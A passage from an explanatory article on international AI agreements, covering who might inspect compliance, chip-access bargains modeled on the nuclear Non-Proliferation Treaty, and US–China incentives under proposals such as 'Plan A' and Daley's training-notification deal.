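They would also have to agree on who inspects. The Lowy Institute argues that a country with frontier AI companies makes a poor inspector, because it could be lenient with its own companies or use inspections to spy on rivals. It proposes Australia, which has no frontier models and helped save the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 by taking the stalled text to the UN General Assembly. The institute concedes that Beijing probably wouldn't see an American ally as neutral.

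### What states would get in return

States accepted nuclear inspections as part of a bargain. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology and could expect help with it, and the five nuclear powers agreed to negotiate on disarmament. Each country also gained some confidence that its neighbors weren't building a bomb.

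Belfield proposes offering countries access to AI chips, much as the nuclear system offers access to reactors. Only countries whose regulation the new agency had certified could import the most advanced AI chips, and the agency would also help spread the benefits of AI. This could work well for the many countries that have to import their chips. Controlling chip exports is also easier to organize than controlling nuclear exports, because many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, while each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

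The offer is much weaker for the two countries that matter most. The US already has most of the world's AI compute, and China is building its own chip industry because the US won't sell it the best chips. Inspections might persuade the US to sell China more. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the US could verify how buyers use exported chips, it might not need to ban sales to whole countries. But China would then depend on a supplier that could cut it off again.

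Plan A would guarantee China a tie in the AI race. According to Astral Codex Ten, China might accept because it is losing, and the US could slow down without falling behind. Other countries would follow the rules in return for data centers, access to the AI and a share of the wealth it produces. The critic on LessWrong doubts that China would see the deal this way. The US lead is perhaps eight months, and China leads in batteries, robots and much else, so Chinese leaders may not believe they need the deal. They might also hesitate to sign one that doesn't say how to settle disputes. Under the plan, each country could destroy the other's computing but would lose its own, and the critic finds no agreed procedure for handling a dispute before that point. Supporters of the plan answer that even a loose arrangement would be better than none.

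Daley describes a smaller bargain, in which neither side has to stop training, but each gives up some secrecy in return for warning of what the other is training. This makes sense if both expect to keep developing AI and neither thinks a short lead would last. If one side believes that being first would give it a permanent advantage, it would lose that advantage by promising to warn its rival, and Daley doesn't expect the leader to sign.
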